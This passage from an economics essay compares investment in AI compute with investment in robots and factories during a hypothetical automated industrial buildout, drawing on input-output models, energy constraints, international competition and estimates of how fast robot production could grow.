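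The output shares do change. In the example, steel falls from a third of total output to a fifth, although the economy makes the same amount of it. For this reason, Binder warns against taking the shares too literally. An investor deciding how to divide money between chips and robots needs the shares, so the objection matters more for that decision than for estimating the growth rate.

The reply also works only if each industry makes one uniform product, but an entry for machinery covers many machines with different prices and uses. Binder argues that the tables are detailed enough to track the underlying tons and kilowatt-hours closely. However, Binder has capital figures for only about 70 groups of industries, so the model gives each detailed industry its group's average. If chip factories need more equipment per dollar of output than other electronics plants, the model understates the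 capital needed to expand compute.

### If some tasks stay human

The economists Jones and Tonetti treat tasks as complements, so the least productive tasks limit total output. When they halt the automation of new tasks in their model, productivity growth falls sharply, even though machines keep getting better at the tasks they already do. A few jobs that only people can do might limit growth in a robot economy in the same way.

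Binder replies that automation frees people to do whatever remains. If humans still have to handle one task in 20, everyone can move to those tasks, and production can grow 20-fold before the economy runs short of workers. At a growth rate of 0.56 a year, that would take a little over five years. Binder thinks people will probably have found ways to automate the rest by then.

This answer works well for a few simple tasks. It is weaker if the remaining work takes years of training or has to happen in particular places, because a former accountant can't immediately maintain chipmaking equipment. The share of tasks that stay human also matters a great deal. If one in five does, production can grow only fivefold, which takes less than three years at the same rate. In a model with fixed proportions, growth would then stop abruptly.

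Binder adds that many of the jobs people mention in this debate do not affect the calculation. An economy can build factories at full speed while humans still work as doctors, lawyers and babysitters. The calculation depends on whether machines can do construction, machining and assembly. So the objection is much stronger against forecasts of total income, which include those services, than against a forecast of physical output.

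### Running out of oil

In Binder's calculation, declining metal ores lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. Copper ore has gone from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to about 0.5 percent today, so mining copper takes more equipment. But iron is abundant, and aluminum can replace copper in most wiring.

Oil is a more serious constraint. Binder estimates that building a second capital stock as large as today's would take 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels, including the fuel burned in the process. About 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. A fivefold expansion would take at least 2.5 trillion, which isn't possible with current technology. Gas and coal would last longer, but burning that much of them would severely damage the climate.

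An economy that switched to electricity would grow more slowly, because solar panels, batteries and reactors take more capital to build than fossil fuel plants do. These are the rates at emergency operating levels and central costs:

| Energy supply | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 0.79 |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas extraction needing five times the capital | 0.58 |
| Nuclear, at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 |
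| Solar with four hours of storage, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 |

The solar figure is probably too high, since four hours of storage would not power factories through a winter night. Given oil depletion, a doubling time of a year and a half or more is therefore a better estimate than ten months, unless production methods also improve.

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how long each industry would need to produce enough of its own product to replace its capital, counting everything its suppliers use as well. Power generation would need almost 1.6 years if today's solar panels supplied the electricity, while machine tool makers would need about a month. Data centers would need about ten days, measured in compute they would have to give up, not in wages saved. Power plants would therefore be the constraint in an electrified economy, because they would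 be much slower to reproduce than either the machine tools that make robots or the data centers that run them.

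## How the split changes the date and speed of the industrial buildout

A fully automated economy could double about once a year, but only after it had built up the right mix of industries, which today's economy lacks. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works out how long it would take to reach that mix once machines can do all the work. Spending on chips instead of factories can delay the first doubling but speed up later ones.

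### An automated sector inside today's economy

Binder starts with a simple case. Investors set up an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes, so its capital grows at the von Neumann growth rate g. The rest of the economy produces Y a year and puts a share s of that into the new sector. If K is the automated sector's capital, then

dK/dt = g·K + s·Y

Starting from nothing, the sector's capital after t years is

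K(t) = (s·Y/g)·(e^(g·t) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the rest of the economy. If a dollar of annual output takes v dollars of capital, this happens when K = v·Y. Solving for the time gives

T = (1/g)·ln(1 + g·v/s)

American investment is about 18 percent of GDP. About 13 percent of GDP goes to physical capital, including housing, and Binder treats that as a rough upper limit on s. With g = 0.6 and v = 3, the formula gives these results:

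| Share of output invested in the automated sector | Years to the first doubling |
|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 |
| 6.5% | 5.6 |
| 1.3% | 8.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 |

They agree with the rounded figures in Binder's post, about five years at 13 percent and about twelve at 0.1 percent.

Cutting physical investment to a tenth delays the first doubling by less than four years, because the automated sector soon grows mostly from its own output. Halving the growth rate g from 0.6 to 0.3 delays it by 2.4 years, compared with 1.1 years for halving physical investment s from 13 to 6.5 percent. Spending on compute can therefore make up for a smaller initial investment in factories if it raises g enough.

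Setting v at 3 is cautious. That value describes the whole American economy, including houses and shops, but a sector that grows at 0.6 a year by reinvesting its output must produce at least 60 cents a year per dollar of capital. It would therefore need at most 1.7 dollars of capital per dollar of output to match the rest of the economy, and the first doubling would take 3.6 years instead of 4.5. A tenfold cut in s would still add a little under four years, so the comparison between chips and factories hardly changes.

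The formula assumes that the automated sector starts from nothing on the day AI becomes good enough to run it, but investors could build some of the factories and robots beforehand. If they had already put in one year's worth of investment at 13 percent, the first doubling would come 3.7 years after that day, about nine months sooner. A second year's worth would save only another six months. If the first year's worth of equipment sat idle for three years and lost 10 percent of its value a year, it would save seven months instead of nine.

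Before AI is ready, a year's investment in robots and factories brings the first doubling forward by about nine months, so the same money should go to compute if it would make AI ready more than nine months sooner. Each further year of investment in robots and factories saves less time, which strengthens the case for compute. The best split is the one at which another dollar would save the same amount of time in either use.

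### Spending a year on compute first

Once AI can run the factories, more compute could still help by improving production methods. As a hypothetical illustration, suppose investors spend the first year's entire 13 percent on compute and build no automated factories. The extra AI improves production methods enough to raise g from 0.6 to 0.8. From the second year on, they put all the money into the automated sector.

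If investors build compute first, the first doubling comes after 1 + 3.7 = 4.7 years, slightly later than the 4.5 years it takes when they build factories immediately. But the automated sector's capital eventually doubles every 0.87 years instead of every 1.16. The compute-first economy catches up after about 5.4 years, and after ten years it has two and a half times as much automated capital as the factory-first economy.

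| Total output compared with today | Years if factories come first | Years if compute comes first | Growth rate needed to make up for the lost year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5 | 4.7 | 0.87 |
| 4 times | 6.3 | 6.0 | 0.76 |
| 8 times | 7.6 | 7.1 | 0.72 |

The best order of investment depends on how far ahead investors are looking. If they care only about the first doubling, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it raises g by at least 0.27, or 45 percent. If they want an economy eight times as large, a gain of 0.12 is enough.

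A gain of 0.27 would be large but not absurd. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, better production methods raise Binder's figure from 0.88 to 1.28 a year, and 0.27 is about two thirds of that increase.

The benefit of waiting a year is limited to improvements that would not have happened otherwise. An economy with capable AI would be redesigning its factories while it built them, and some lessons come only from running real plants. If most of the better methods would have arrived anyway, the benefit is small.

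Investors can also fund both at once. Suppose half of the first year's money went to factories and the other half bought enough compute for the same rise to 0.8. The first doubling would come after 4.2 years, earlier than with factories alone, and the growth rate needed to break even would fall from 0.87 to 0.70. If the first servers bring most of the benefit, as the diminishing returns in the earlier sections suggest, splitting the money is better than spending the first year only on compute.

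### Rebuilding 71 industries

The simple formula treats all capital in the automated sector as interchangeable, but a real economy cannot turn restaurants into foundries. Binder therefore models the transition industry by industry, using a 71-sector version of the US input-output tables because the 398-sector version makes the calculation too slow.

At every moment a planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. With A, B, D, c and e as in the previous section's material balance, x as output and k as installed capacity, the main conditions are

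A·x + B·(dk/dt) + D·k + c + e ≤ x

x ≤ k

An industry can't produce more than its equipment allows, and the economy can't invest more of any good than is left from production after replacement, consumption and exports. The planner may leave factories idle. Consumption and trade stay at today's levels.

The planner's goal is the largest possible economy at the end of the period, with the mix of industries that grows fastest. The choice of goal matters less when the horizon is long enough because, by the turnpike theorem, the planner should first move to the fastest-growing mix whatever the economy is eventually meant to produce. For example, a planner who ultimately wants shoes should still start with machine tools and switch to shoes near the end.

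Industries expand at very different speeds, so the economy has no single doubling date. Machinery and primary metals double within months because a growing economy needs far more of them than the US makes now. Utilities, which supply electricity, are the slowest of the important industries because they are already large and take a lot of capital to expand. Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size because every other industry uses energy.

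| Scenario | Fastest growth rate per year | Years until utilities double | Quadruple | Reach 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor, current operations | 0.57 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and compute at central costs | 0.53 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| The same costs, with plants at emergency utilization | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

In Binder's later essay, these results imply that electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in two more. The cost of robots and chips adds only about two months to the first doubling. Running equipment around the clock saves almost two years, partly because existing factories can start producing more right away.

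At current operating levels, with g = 0.53 and s at 13 percent, the simple formula gives 4.9 years, close to the detailed model's 4.3. At emergency utilization it gives 4.0 years, well above the 2.4 in the table. The formula leaves out the extra output from existing plants and holds investment at 13 percent, while the planner in the detailed model invests far more as the economy grows.

The detailed model keeps the fixed robot and compute requirements of Binder's first calculation, so the planner cannot change the ratio of robots to compute, and extra chips never improve production methods. The model is therefore good evidence on how long the physical buildout takes, but it cannot show whether prioritizing compute for a year would be worthwhile.

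#### Waiting for buildings

The figures above assume that new equipment starts working as soon as someone pays for it. In another version, Binder adds a delay, so that investment uses up steel, machinery and labor immediately but the new factory or power plant opens later. The next table combines this delay with limits on saving, with every case at emergency utilization.

| Highest share of output invested | First doubling, no delay | First doubling, half-year delay | First doubling, one-year delay | Quadrupling, half-year delay |
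|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 70% or more | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6–5.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years | 6.6 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.5 years |

At high saving rates, a one-year construction delay postpones the buildout by more than three years, because each round of construction has to wait for the one before it. Shortening the delay from a year to six months brings the buildout forward by about a year and a half, roughly as much as raising the saving rate from 30 percent to 70 percent.

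Binder considers an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic for robot crews that work day and night. The fastest large factories today take about six months from groundbreaking to operation, but most take one to two years. The lower estimate therefore requires a robot economy to match the best current projects almost everywhere. The delay would probably be longer while automated construction is still new.

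One of the better arguments for spending on compute early is that AI could shorten delays by planning construction well, without any new robots. It could coordinate suppliers, prefabricate parts and catch design errors before crews pour concrete. In the toy formula, this would raise g.

#### Why saving more stops helping

The US couldn't invest 70 percent of its output immediately without cutting consumption, and the model assumes people keep today's living standards. Even if consumption doesn't grow, investment passes 60 percent of output only in the second year and approaches 90 percent by the fourth. A 70 percent ceiling on investment therefore hardly affects the first doubling.

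A second limit is the capacity of the industries that make capital goods, which are only a small part of today's economy. If families save money by eating at home, the restaurants' idle kitchens can't be used to make machine tools. More saving therefore lets investors bid up the price of machines but doesn't increase the number available, at least until machine makers expand their own plants.

Binder's essay describes this scramble. Investors would bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, and physical goods would at first become more expensive. Idle factories would reopen, and factory employment might even rise during the boom. A buyer who paid peak prices for machinery would lose money once supply caught up and prices fell. Under the net return rule, that expected fall in price is a reason to buy less machinery at the peak.

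When machine makers are already producing all they can, some of the money investors spend on compute would not have built any more factories. Compute spending then reduces factory building by less than the size of the compute budget suggests, as long as the chip industry isn't competing for the same machines, builders and electricity.

Saving less slows the transition but doesn't stop it. If people save 20 percent of output, close to the current American investment rate, utilities still double in just under six years, assuming no construction delays. Consumption can also grow during the transition, but not immediately, because several industries now sell their entire surplus to consumers and have nothing left for expansion. Even if consumption starts rising rapidly after a year, the first doubling takes about 3.2 years instead of 2.4.

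Taking apart existing buildings and equipment would barely speed up the buildout. The US has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but much of it is housing, shops and hospitals that people still use, and a house has few parts that a factory needs. Even if the planner recovered an unrealistically large share of each asset's value, the first doubling would come only a few months sooner. This fits the low resale values that Ramey and Shapiro found for aerospace equipment.

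Binder expects the first doubling to take four to five years after full automation. The estimate leaves out any delay while investors hesitate to move their money, which would make the doubling take longer. It also starts from the economy of 2017, so the transition will be shorter if companies build more machine tools, power plants and robot factories before AI can do all the work.

### Three stages with different investment needs

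Binder starts with machines that can already do everything. Forethought's note on the industrial explosion also covers the years before that, and each of its three stages calls for a different split.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI systems can follow their work and advise them on each step. AI would also coordinate large numbers of people on complicated projects and improve how whole factories run. Investment goes mostly to compute, because the workers and most of the machinery already exist.

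Forethought estimates that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers would become twice as productive, better management would triple the output of firms, and twice as many people would do manual work after losing office jobs. These figures look too high. The threefold gain from management comes from comparing the best firms with the average, but Binder expects AI to close only about a third of such gaps. New manual workers also need tools and buildings, so doubling the manual workforce wouldn't double output until investors paid for more of both.

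In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the workers. The machines' share of the work rises gradually, while people keep the tasks where they have the biggest advantage. Forethought expects robots to specialize at first in making more robots, because that is where they are most valuable. This stage needs heavy physical investment, and Binder's transition model applies to its later part.

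The third stage consists of very small machines that build things at the molecular scale. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, and Forethought uses them as a rough guide to what might be possible. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests that physical capacity might eventually double in days or weeks. The comparison shows that complex self-copying systems can be fast, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could build such systems to specification, since rats need other organisms for food and cannot make steel.

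Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start after the *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in AI capabilities driven by AI doing AI research, and to proceed more slowly at first. Cognitive tasks are easier to automate than physical ones, as explained at the start, and AI technology is improving faster. AI algorithms double in efficiency at least once a year, while Forethought guesses that robot technology takes one to four years to do the same.

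The two feedback loops also run at different speeds. A better AI model can help train the next one within months, while producing a better robot first requires a factory. The most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years, but Forethought expects a doubling to take roughly one year once AI can run the robots.

Much of this argument favors spending on compute first, but Forethought's figures on learning favor building robots early. In many industries, costs fall as cumulative production grows, and from those records Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, then the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and so on until physical limits stop the process. The first three doublings would take three years, and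 all the later ones together would take less than three more.

Experience of that kind comes from building and using robots. Compute can make each robot more useful and get more out of the data robots collect, but it can't entirely replace production. Early investment in robots therefore also raises later growth, so a compute-first year has a smaller advantage than it appears to have in the toy example.

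### If superintelligence arrives first

The opposing view is that AI far beyond human ability would make the industrial buildout so fast that investors should invest little in factories beforehand. An AI company could let its systems improve themselves first. The resulting superintelligence would design much better machines, test them in thousands of laboratories at once, and run only the experiments needed to choose between the best candidates. Its first factories would then be far better than any built earlier. Forethought acknowledges that growth could be faster if AI developed something like advanced nanotechnology before an industrial explosion.

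The next table applies the toy formula to cases where investors build no automated factories until AI has found methods that allow the growth rate in the left column.

| Growth rate after waiting | Years from then to the first doubling | Longest wait that doesn't delay it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 0.8 years |
| 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.3 years |
| 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.6 years |
| 3.0 | 1.4 | 3.1 years |

At a growth rate of 3, capital doubles every 12 weeks. If more compute could deliver that rate within three years, spending everything on compute would be the right choice even for someone who cared only about factories. Waiting more than 4.5 years delays the first doubling, no matter how good the new methods are.

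Growth may not jump so far so soon, partly because some industrial steps take a fixed time with known materials. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes time for concrete to harden, furnace linings to cure and new chip factories to reduce their defects in its estimates of the fastest possible construction. Better designs could avoid some of these steps, but finding and proving them also takes experiments.

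Existing companies are another obstacle. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, has built up equipment and practical knowledge over years, and some of that knowledge is only in its employees' heads. An AI company could offer to buy that knowledge, but ASML could hold out for a large share of the profits or wait for a rival to offer more. Starting over without such firms would take months or longer, even for a very capable AI. This obstacle would be smaller if the AI company had no rival or could buy the suppliers it needed.

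Faster growth may not require superintelligence. A commenter on the third part of the series argued that most industrial machines, with the possible exceptions of ovens and electric motors, run proportionally faster when they are smaller. The commenter estimated that equipment at a fifth of normal size could reproduce itself in about five weeks. This is one engineer's rough estimate, but it suggests that doubling times depend on design choices that nobody has had much reason to explore.

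Whether superintelligence comes first is probably the biggest uncertainty in the timing of physical investment. Investors who think this is possible but not certain should spend heavily on compute while still building things that would be useful either way. Power plants and general-purpose machine tools are safer choices than factories designed around today's robots.

### Competition between countries

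A country with a dangerous rival might not be able to accept a later first doubling in exchange for faster growth afterwards, even if that trade would be reasonable for a country on its own. In the compute-first example, the country that builds factories immediately has two and a half times as much automated capital after two years as the country that waits, and a third more after four. The country that waits catches up after 5.4 years. A government that fears war within five years would therefore build factories sooner than the investment returns alone would justify.

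One of the original uses of input-output analysis was to estimate how quickly industry could switch to making weapons. Binder recounts that military planners paid for Leontief's tables for this reason. Industrial capacity would matter even more in an automated economy, which could produce arms without taking workers from other jobs and would need fewer soldiers to use them.

Binder observes that when output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. That is true after the transition but overstates the lead at the beginning. Suppose two countries follow the toy model with the same investment, and one starts two years later. When the leader's total output first doubles, its automated sector is four times as large as the follower's. Its total output is only 60 percent larger, because both countries still have their old economies, but the gap widens from then on.

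A country can also get ahead by saving more, but during the early years an earlier start on machine tools and power plants is worth much more. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two countries of equal size that could both grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. However, both countries already have the right mix of industries. In the 71-sector model, raising the saving rate from 50 to 70 percent brings the first doubling forward by only about two months, because machine makers can't expand any faster.

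Rivalry also makes it harder for countries to hold back. Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighboring state. If the US banned them and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to a ban, others would be free to start building. Each government therefore has a reason to build before it is sure the technology is worth the money.

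In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes what such a race might look like in the US. AI companies would automate their own research as fast as possible while working with the government to build new weapons and robot factories to beat China. In that account, rivalry increases spending on both compute and industry, so the physical share would not necessarily rise.

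The case for a larger physical share is that a rival can steal an AI model or copy a better production method much faster than it can build a thousand factories. If the compute-first country's discoveries leaked after two years, the country that had started with factories would have both the factories and the new methods. Compute could still be the better military investment if a small lead in AI let one side disable the other's industry through cyberattacks or sabotage. Both data centers and robot factories are easy to find and bomb.

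The security benefit of early robot factories doesn't make them profitable for private companies. A company that builds one three years too soon bears the whole loss, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of the country. Governments that want the capacity early would probably have to pay for it through subsidies, loan guarantees or advance orders.

### Limits on both compute and robots in *AI 2040*

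Governments might instead agree to slow down. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, the US and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, governments limit how quickly new compute and robots come into use, and auction permits for both.

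Growth is still extremely fast. A forum post with highlights of the interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, gives GDP growth of about 85 percent a year by 2032–33. Countries enforce a ceiling of one doubling a year by trading a limited number of compute permits. According to a footnote in the scenario, world GDP grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling every 1.3 years. Binder's model reaches that pace only after the transition, so the scenario needs either a head start on physical capacity or better production methods than those of 2017.

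Neither the AI Futures Project's announcement nor *A short summary of AI 2040* gives a split of investment between compute and robots. The summary is positive about the plan but calls for more detail on its forecasts for automating robotics. Working out a split would require that detail.

The plan's conditions for building more data centers have little to do with financial returns. According to the summary, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, considers building more a good idea only if fast growth in compute brings big benefits, such as staying ahead of secret AI projects, and if countries can reliably verify what the data centers are doing and reliably destroy the hardware if the agreement collapses. If any of these conditions fails, more compute makes the world less safe.

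Permits would add to the price that private investors compare with the return on a server or a robot. If the auctions worked well, permit prices would rise until both investments earned the same net return. The governments' two limits would then determine the split, and governments could tell from the permit prices which limit was holding back more valuable production.

A limit on compute would also slow the growth of robots, because every robot needs some compute. But this effect weakens as software improves. If each server could control twice as many robots, the same compute limit would allow twice as much physical work. Governments that wanted to hold growth to one doubling a year would then have to tighten the compute limit or rely on the limit on robots.

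## Shared bottlenecks and mutual support between chips and robots

Chips and robots depend on each other even without government limits. Data centers, chip factories and robot factories all need electricity, construction crews, transformers, electronics and precision machine tools, so a boom in one can make the others more expensive. But more compute also makes robots more useful, and capable robots could help build chip factories and power plants.

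### Competition for builders

In 2026 most of the pressure comes from data centers. The cost of building one in the US rose 13 percent in a year, about three times the average annual increase of the past decade, according to a survey by the project management company Turner & Townsend, reported in International Business Times' *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%* (2026). Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) reports that more than half the experts in the same survey called power a major obstacle, and that a grid connection typically takes one to two years.

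Electricians are especially scarce. Their union estimates that electrical subcontractors receive 45 to 70 percent of a data center's construction budget, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called the shortage of electricians the biggest problem slowing the company's US expansion, according to Fortune (2026).

Other builders lose workers to data centers. In Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI and its partners are building a data center, one local company lost 42 workers in a day, and a homebuilder says houses now take two months longer to build. Scotty Wristen, who runs an electrical firm there, told CNBC that data centers pay at least triple what the firm can offer. The gap may be smaller, since Tom's Hardware gives Wristen's rate as $20 an hour and the data centers' as up to $35, plus overtime and benefits.

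Data centers still have a modest effect on construction labor nationally, and the shortages are concentrated in certain trades and regions. Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) forecasts that data centers will make up 4.5 percent of American construction in 2030. The Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimates that construction as a whole needs 349,000 additional workers in 2026, mostly to replace retirees.

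Evidence that data centers are delaying automated factories in particular is thin. The closest evidence comes from Asia, where companies are putting up industrial buildings partly to automate. According to *AI熱潮推升數據中心需求 亞洲營建成本受壓* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on another Turner & Townsend survey, nearly 70 percent of Asian markets report tight or badly insufficient capacity for data center projects, and 82 percent are short of mechanical, electrical and plumbing workers. Automated factories need workers in the same trades.

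### Who gives way when power is scarce

Electricity takes longer to double than any other important sector in Binder's transition model, and it is already a source of conflict between data centers and factories. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, pays generators to keep capacity ready for peak demand. The price it pays rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day in 2024 to $329.17 in 2026. Data centers accounted for about 40 percent of the $16.4 billion cost of the latest capacity auction, according to The Next Web's *AI data centres are driving up power bills* (2026), which draws on a Reuters review.

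Manufacturers pay part of the bill through higher electricity prices. In the year to December 2025, industrial electricity prices rose 31 percent in Pennsylvania and 26 percent in Ohio, compared with 7 percent nationally. The monthly capacity charge for Belden Brick, an Ohio company, rose from $1,600 to $12,000.

E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) points to power plant retirements and changes in the design of PJM's market, as well as data centers, as causes of higher prices. It also notes that California and New York had some of the largest price increases while their electricity demand fell. Still, PJM says that companies can build data centers faster than the power plants to serve them.

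When power prices rise, factories cut back before data centers do, because the increase is small relative to the price of a server. PJM's capacity price has risen by about $110,000 a year per megawatt. If one of Binder's $425,000 server installations draws 12 kilowatts, its owner pays about $1,300 more a year, or 0.3 percent of the purchase price. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, an essay on robot economics, Todd puts the power use of Tesla's Optimus at about 0.3 kilowatts, so running a robot like that around the clock would cost only $33 more a year.

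Expensive electricity does little to discourage running servers or robots, but it hurts the makers of bricks, steel and aluminum, whose products go into every factory and power plant. Since a fully automated economy would spend far more on buildings and machinery than on robot bodies, higher electricity costs for these manufacturers are probably the main way a compute boom could slow physical automation.

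High prices also bring in new suppliers. Industrial Info Resources' *Strong Electrical Transformer Demand Drives U.S. Manufacturing Projects* describes investment in American transformer plants. New plants would help robot factories too. De Lombaerde's *Manufacturers Can Barely Keep Up With the Data Center Gold Rush* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the heads of Carrier, 3M and BorgWarner all spoke of rapid growth from data centers and of adding capacity. The effect of BorgWarner's move on robotics is less clear, because the company makes car parts, and the car industry is among the most likely suppliers of robot parts.

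### How chips and robots raise each other's returns

Robots need compute to control them, so a chip shortage could make physical automation more expensive. At Binder's prices, a robot and its compute cost about $44,000, including $14,000 for the compute. If a shortage doubled the price of that compute, the pair would cost $58,000, about a third more, even if robot bodies stayed the same price.

Compute can also make up for simpler hardware. Denain and Rivière, whose study of robot production is discussed below, give the example of Physical Intelligence, a robotics company whose robots do high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand, and each additional joint uses parts that are hard to make in large numbers. If training a better control model lets a robot do the same job with a simpler hand, spending on compute eases the shortage of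 those parts.

Robots could in turn support compute by wiring data centers, pouring the foundations of power plants and staffing chip factories. Compute projects now face labor shortages in these jobs, so a robot that could do an electrician's work would be worth more than electricians' share of ordinary wages suggests. No robot can do that work reliably yet, so for the next few years most of the support will probably go from compute to robots.

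*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides AI's effect on its own progress into three feedback loops. AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and work with robots to build more chips. Only the last loop depends on large amounts of physical work.

They roughly estimate that chip production could eventually grow 300,000-fold using energy captured on Earth. At the time, AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, and that share could perhaps rise a hundredfold if AI outbid other users. The remaining factor of 3,000 would come from solar power, so most of the possible growth requires building an enormous amount of physical equipment.

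Forethought estimates a roughly 50 percent chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress, compared with 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. By these subjective estimates, the chip production loop, which involves robots, is the most likely to keep accelerating, though it would also be the slowest to start.

### A condition for accelerating growth

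Ideas usually get harder to find, so a feedback loop between technologies can fade instead of accelerating. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out when it accelerates, using a model in which research and automation in one research sector make research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates a second, economic feedback loop. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if the two kinds of feedback together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas.

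A simplified version with two technologies shows how this works. It is an illustration, not their general formula. Let C be the level of computing technology and P the level of physical technology, such as machinery and robot designs. Their growth rates are

growth rate of C = a·C^(−u)·P^v

growth rate of P = b·P^(−w)·C^z

Here a and b are constants. The exponents u and w measure how much harder progress gets as each technology advances, after counting any help it gives its own research. The exponents v and z measure how much each technology speeds up progress in the other, including through the extra output that pays for research. If all four are positive, growth eventually accelerates when

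v·z > u·w

Suppose u and w are both 0.5. With v and z at 0.4, the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.25, so growth slows. With v and z at 0.6, the left side rises to 0.36, which exceeds 0.25, so growth speeds up. Neither technology could sustain acceleration alone in this example. If computing stopped helping physical technology, z would be zero, and progress in both would slow no matter how much physical technology helped computing.

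If software research can sustain itself, u is negative and computing needs no support from the physical side. Forethought considers this about as likely as not.

In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrate to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of tasks in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances quickly enough. In reality, physical constraints would prevent such runaway growth.

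Davidson and colleagues' model includes research sectors and automation, but no separate investment in robots. Robots could help achieve the 5 percent of automation outside software, or raise the output that pays for research. But 5 percent is small enough that software might achieve it without general-purpose robots, so the result is little help in deciding how many robots an investor should buy. It does suggest that a small amount of automation outside software can matter a great deal when software research is already fully automated.

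The formula also covers only improvements in technology. Robots that make more robots of the same design expand the economy at a steady rate, as in Binder's calculation. Growth accelerates only if the robots also speed up the search for better designs, perhaps by running experiments or generating training data.

### How quickly robot production could grow

In the Epoch AI study *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask how many robots the world could produce if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that demand is enormous and money is no obstacle, but that ordinary engineers and workers run the expansion. They look at past surges in production and check which factories and components would run short.

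The past surges include American fighter planes, whose production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War shock and 2.8-fold afterwards. Soviet tank production went from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. In the most comparable cases, the annual multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Denain and Rivière apply this range to today's robots:

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Doubling time after a demand shock |
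|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | – |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 5–8 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years | 10–16 months |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | 10–16 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 10–16 months |

The range for robotic arms looks slightly optimistic. Arm production has been growing by about 9 percent a year. Multiplying that annual growth factor of 1.09 by 1.4 gives about 1.52, or a doubling time of almost 20 months. Denain and Rivière also warn against trusting the rapid trend for humanoids, because most buyers want them for research or marketing and the numbers are tiny.

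#### The parts that would run short

The world makes enough cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring for a huge increase in robot production. The closest thing to a hard limit is the supply of *precision reducers*, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Factories make about 3 million reducers of one main type, the planetary reducer, each year. A typical humanoid needs six, so even if all of them went into humanoids, there would be enough for only 500,000 robots a year.

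Reducers are much easier to make than advanced chips. Their tolerances are in micrometers instead of nanometers, and their makers don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think that a demand shock could increase reducer output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030.

Their overall estimate is a little more cautious because factories also take time to build. If the shock came at the end of 2027, they consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck. Highly dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot, which would lower the output that reducer supply allows from 5 to 15 million robots to between 1.7 and 5 million.

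Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those factories would take roughly 40,000 construction workers, about a ninth of the number that the American construction industry alone needs to add in 2026. Robot factories would therefore add little to the total demand for builders, though they would compete with data centers for some trades.

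The robots would increase demand for chips and electricity. At Binder's ratio, 10 million robots working around the clock would need about 330,000 server installations, containing 2.7 million AI chips and costing $140 billion. Based on the earlier power figures, the servers would draw about 4 gigawatts and the robots another 3. A country that built the robots without reserving chips and electricity for them would have to leave many idle.

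These figures also imply a limit on how much can usefully be spent on humanoids. Ten million humanoids at $30,000 each cost $300 billion. Offering manufacturers twice as much in 2030 would probably raise prices more than production, unless someone had paid for reducer plants and assembly lines a couple of years earlier.

### Converting car factories

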